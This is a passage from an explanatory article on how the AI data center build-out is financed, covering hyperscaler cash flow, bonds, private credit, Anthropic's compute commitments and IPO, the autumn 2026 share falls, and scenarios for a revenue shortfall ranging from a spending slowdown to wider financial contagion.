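Adding these amounts would count some money twice, because a company can, for example, sell bonds and use the proceeds to pay rent.

Cash from existing businesses still pays for most of the construction. In the third quarter Microsoft had free cash flow of $18.6 billion, but Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion, Google's minus $9.1 billion and Meta's minus $2.1 billion, according to 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Together, the four companies' capital spending exceeded their cash from operations by about $26 billion, so operations covered roughly 87% of it. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) puts the shortfall at $25 billion. Cash capital spending had risen 108% in a year, while cash from operations had risen only 10.4%.

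AI accounts for only part of the shortfall. A $5.2 billion European Union fine also reduced Google's cash flow, as did stocking up on chips to sell.

Bonds fill part of the gap. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Someone who buys a Google bond has a claim on the whole company, including its advertising business. A half-empty data center would hurt Google's shareholders long before it stopped Google from repaying its lenders.

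Private credit, lending by investment funds rather than banks, often has less backing. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's AI chips and leased them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for $31 billion of senior debt, which the borrower repays first, and $4.5 billion of junior debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

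Suppose Anthropic stopped paying before any of the debt was repaid, and the chips sold for a hypothetical $15 billion. The senior lenders would take all of that, Broadcom would owe them most of the remaining $16 billion they were owed, and the junior lenders would lose everything. Forkast puts Anthropic's total chip-lease debt of this kind, which doesn't appear on its balance sheet, at $71 billion.

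Under a long lease, by contrast, the tenant owes rent even if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic, for example, has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus owned by the data center company TeraWulf. If Anthropic fails, TeraWulf and its lenders have to find another tenant.

Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. In April 2026 Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to InterCapital. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years. Up to a quarter of that spending could in effect be Amazon's own money returning as revenue. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both its investment and the sales. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a much larger investment of this kind, $100 billion in OpenAI (Fortune,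 2025).

### Promises that are hard to cancel

Anthropic's spending commitments had grown from $895 billion to $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

After the first year, the payments up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to be 72% above its third-quarter pace just to cover them, leaving nothing for salaries. At its latest growth rate, revenue would reach that level in two quarters, but if growth stopped, Anthropic would depend on investors to make the payments.

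Anthropic has some time. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, as Nolan reported. Its stock market listing on November 19 raised another $81.3 billion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). The two amounts together are about three times what it owes in the first year.

Of the original $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion was less firm because it came from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting permits, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first 12 months, so Anthropic has little room to cut its bills quickly. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion over the life of their contracts,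 with some exceptions, even if it doesn't use the computing.

Anthropic has a much looser contract with SpaceX. It pays $1.25 billion a month and could pay up to $45 billion by May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment is less than $4 billion.

The hyperscalers have also committed to future spending. According to Fitzgerald, Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion for leases and other obligations. Together they equal more than five years of Google's capital spending at its 2026 rate, though they also cover energy and chips for resale.

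The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the figure isn't an estimate of losses. Most of these commitments buy something useful, and the companies will cover much of the cost from ordinary income.

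The danger is that one company often commits to spending money because another has promised to pay it. Google may order chips because Anthropic has promised to rent them. If Anthropic can't pay, Google still owes the chipmaker.

### Why AI shares fell

Investors became more critical of this spending in October. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after the company reported negative free cash flow, although it still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. Investors reacted better to Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow.

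The wider market followed. Dow Jones reported that AI-related shares, led by Nvidia's, swung wildly in the weeks before November 26. In the week of November 16 alone, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, then regained part of it.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, linked volatile markets to uncertainty about how quickly companies will build data centers and how much AI investment will earn. It also cited the conflict in the Middle East and worries about government debt, which had helped to raise interest rates. Some hedge funds were also reducing their borrowing, which made the price moves larger. In October, Blodget's *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026) had connected falling shares in CoreWeave and similar companies with rising interest rates and slower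 growth at Anthropic.

The fall shows that investors had become less sure of the profits from AI, or wanted a higher return for waiting. It doesn't measure the revenue gap, because share prices can fall without any change in expected revenue. For example, a payment of $100 due in five years is worth $78 today at an interest rate of 5% and $71 at 7%, a drop of 9%. A rise in share prices wouldn't have shown that customers will spend $6 trillion, either.

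Lower share prices do make the gap harder to finance. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale, according to an October headline on Radar Digital. If its share price fell by 12%, it would have to issue 14% more shares to raise the same amount. But investors hadn't stopped funding AI. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price in the same week that the Nasdaq's companies lost $4 trillion in market value.

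### Three ways a shortfall could play out

| Outcome | Signs to look for | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending slows and the required revenue falls with it | Hyperscalers cut their plans because of weak demand; chip orders fall | Some customers' spending has stalled, but hyperscalers plan to spend more in 2027 |
| Weaker builders and their lenders fail | Neoclouds can't refinance their debt; guarantors have to pay; stronger firms buy data centers cheaply | Neocloud shares have fallen sharply and borrowing costs have risen |
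| A wider financial crisis | Investors sell government bonds to cover AI losses; unrelated companies can't borrow; banks take large losses | Volatile markets, but limited spillovers |

The outcomes can overlap. If a few weaker builders failed, for example, lenders would probably become more cautious and spending would slow.

### Spending slows

Each $100 billion that builders cut from their yearly plans lowers Bain's required revenue by $400 billion. A slowdown is therefore the easiest way to close much of the gap, although it wouldn't recover money already spent.

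Builders can cut spending on servers faster than spending on data centers. About 65% of what Google spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centers. A company can leave part of a finished building empty and order fewer servers, unless it has already committed to buying them.

Chipmakers and construction firms would still lose sales in a slowdown, and the economy could lose an important source of growth. In September 2025 George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank wrote that the United States would be in or close to a recession without technology spending. The hyperscalers' capital spending has roughly doubled since then.

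One early sign is that spending by the top 1% of AI spenders peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The data cover more than 85,000 US businesses and come from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software. Price cuts may explain part of this, since a company can use more AI for the same money. The builders haven't reacted. Microsoft cut its plan for 2026, but because of late deliveries rather than weak demand.

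### Weaker builders fail

Neoclouds, the newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, are most at risk from a shortfall. They have borrowed heavily and, unlike Google or Amazon, have no large older business to cover their losses.

Hong reports that Gartner warns owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if AI providers keep spending at their current pace. That is almost half of the $7.5 trillion Gartner expects the providers to spend from 2025 through 2030. A write-down lowers an asset's value in the accounts because the owner no longer expects it to earn as much. No cash leaves the company at that point, but the loss can still put a company with a lot of debt out of business.

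Suppose a neocloud has $10 billion of chips and $8 billion of debt. If it writes the chips down by 40%, they are worth $6 billion, less than it owes, and lenders may refuse to renew its loans. The same $4 billion loss would be less than 25% of AWS's third-quarter operating profit.

The chips would keep working after a bankruptcy. By Tunguz's formula, a company that buys $100 billion of new chips with a five-year life needs about $42 billion of revenue a year, while one that gets them for half price needs only about $21 billion. The original owners and lenders take the loss, and it then takes less AI revenue to pay for the same computing. But the new owner can also charge less, which puts pressure on every competitor that paid full price.

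Rising interest rates make failures more likely. If the rate on those $100 billion of chips rises from 5% to 7%, the required revenue increases from about $42 billion to $45 billion a year. A hyperscaler can delay borrowing when rates are high, but a neocloud with debt coming due can't.

This outcome can happen without a $6 trillion shortfall or a fall in AI revenue, because a company that borrowed expecting very fast growth can fail if growth is fast but slower than that.

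### The trouble spreads

A shortfall would cause a financial crisis only if losses spread from AI companies to lenders and markets that have little to do with AI. The Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others.

Losses from a shortfall could spread mainly through borrowing. Suppose a fund holds $100 of investments, bought with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of its own. If its AI shares lose $10, half of its own money is gone, and its lenders may demand repayment. To raise cash quickly, the fund sells whatever is easiest to sell, often government bonds. Bond prices then fall, and other funds that own them have to sell too.

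Hidden obligations could make this worse. When a hyperscaler guarantees the debt of a separate company, the guarantee may not appear as debt in its accounts. Investors who can't tell which companies are exposed may stop lending to all of them.

Governments are also less able to help than they once were. Their debts are rising, and in several rich countries the interest rate they pay on new bonds is near a two-decade high. The Bank of England thinks demand for AI financing may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

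The Bank has found only limited spillovers so far and judges the UK financial system to be resilient. The week of November 16 was a partial test. Investors lost more on paper in five days than Gartner thinks owners might have to write down by 2030, and no crisis followed. But shareholders expect prices to move, and a loss on shares doesn't force a company to stop paying its debts, so the same loss on loans would be much more dangerous.

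The risk could grow as debt pays for more of the construction. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years to come from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt. It now expects financing needs to rise again in 2027 and more kinds of lender to become involved.

### Why the gap is not a forecast of collapse

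Nobody owes the $6 trillion, and builders haven't yet spent the $1.5 trillion that would require it. A shortfall in 2031 can cause losses only on what companies have built or committed to buying by then.

Forecasts of a gap have also been poor guides to timing, because builders can keep spending for some time after someone points out a gap. In 2025 Bain expected AI revenue in 2030 to fall $800 billion short of what was needed. Over the next year builders spent far more than before, and revenue at the two largest labs grew more than fivefold. Bain could still be right, since 2030 is years away.

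S&P Global Ratings, whose research 第一财经 cites, doesn't treat collapse as the most likely outcome either. It expects six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by 2029. The agency is watching for weak AI sales, fading demand, excess capacity and contracts that work like debt, any of which could delay that recovery.

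A slowdown with some bankruptcies is more likely than a general collapse. The best argument for a collapse is that long contracts could keep companies spending after demand had weakened, but those contracts cover only part of the spending planned for 2031. For the rest, builders would have to keep raising money for years while revenue fell short. They now depend on selling shares and bonds, which investors could refuse to buy at any sale. The reaction to Meta's and Google's results in October suggests that some would refuse well before 2031.
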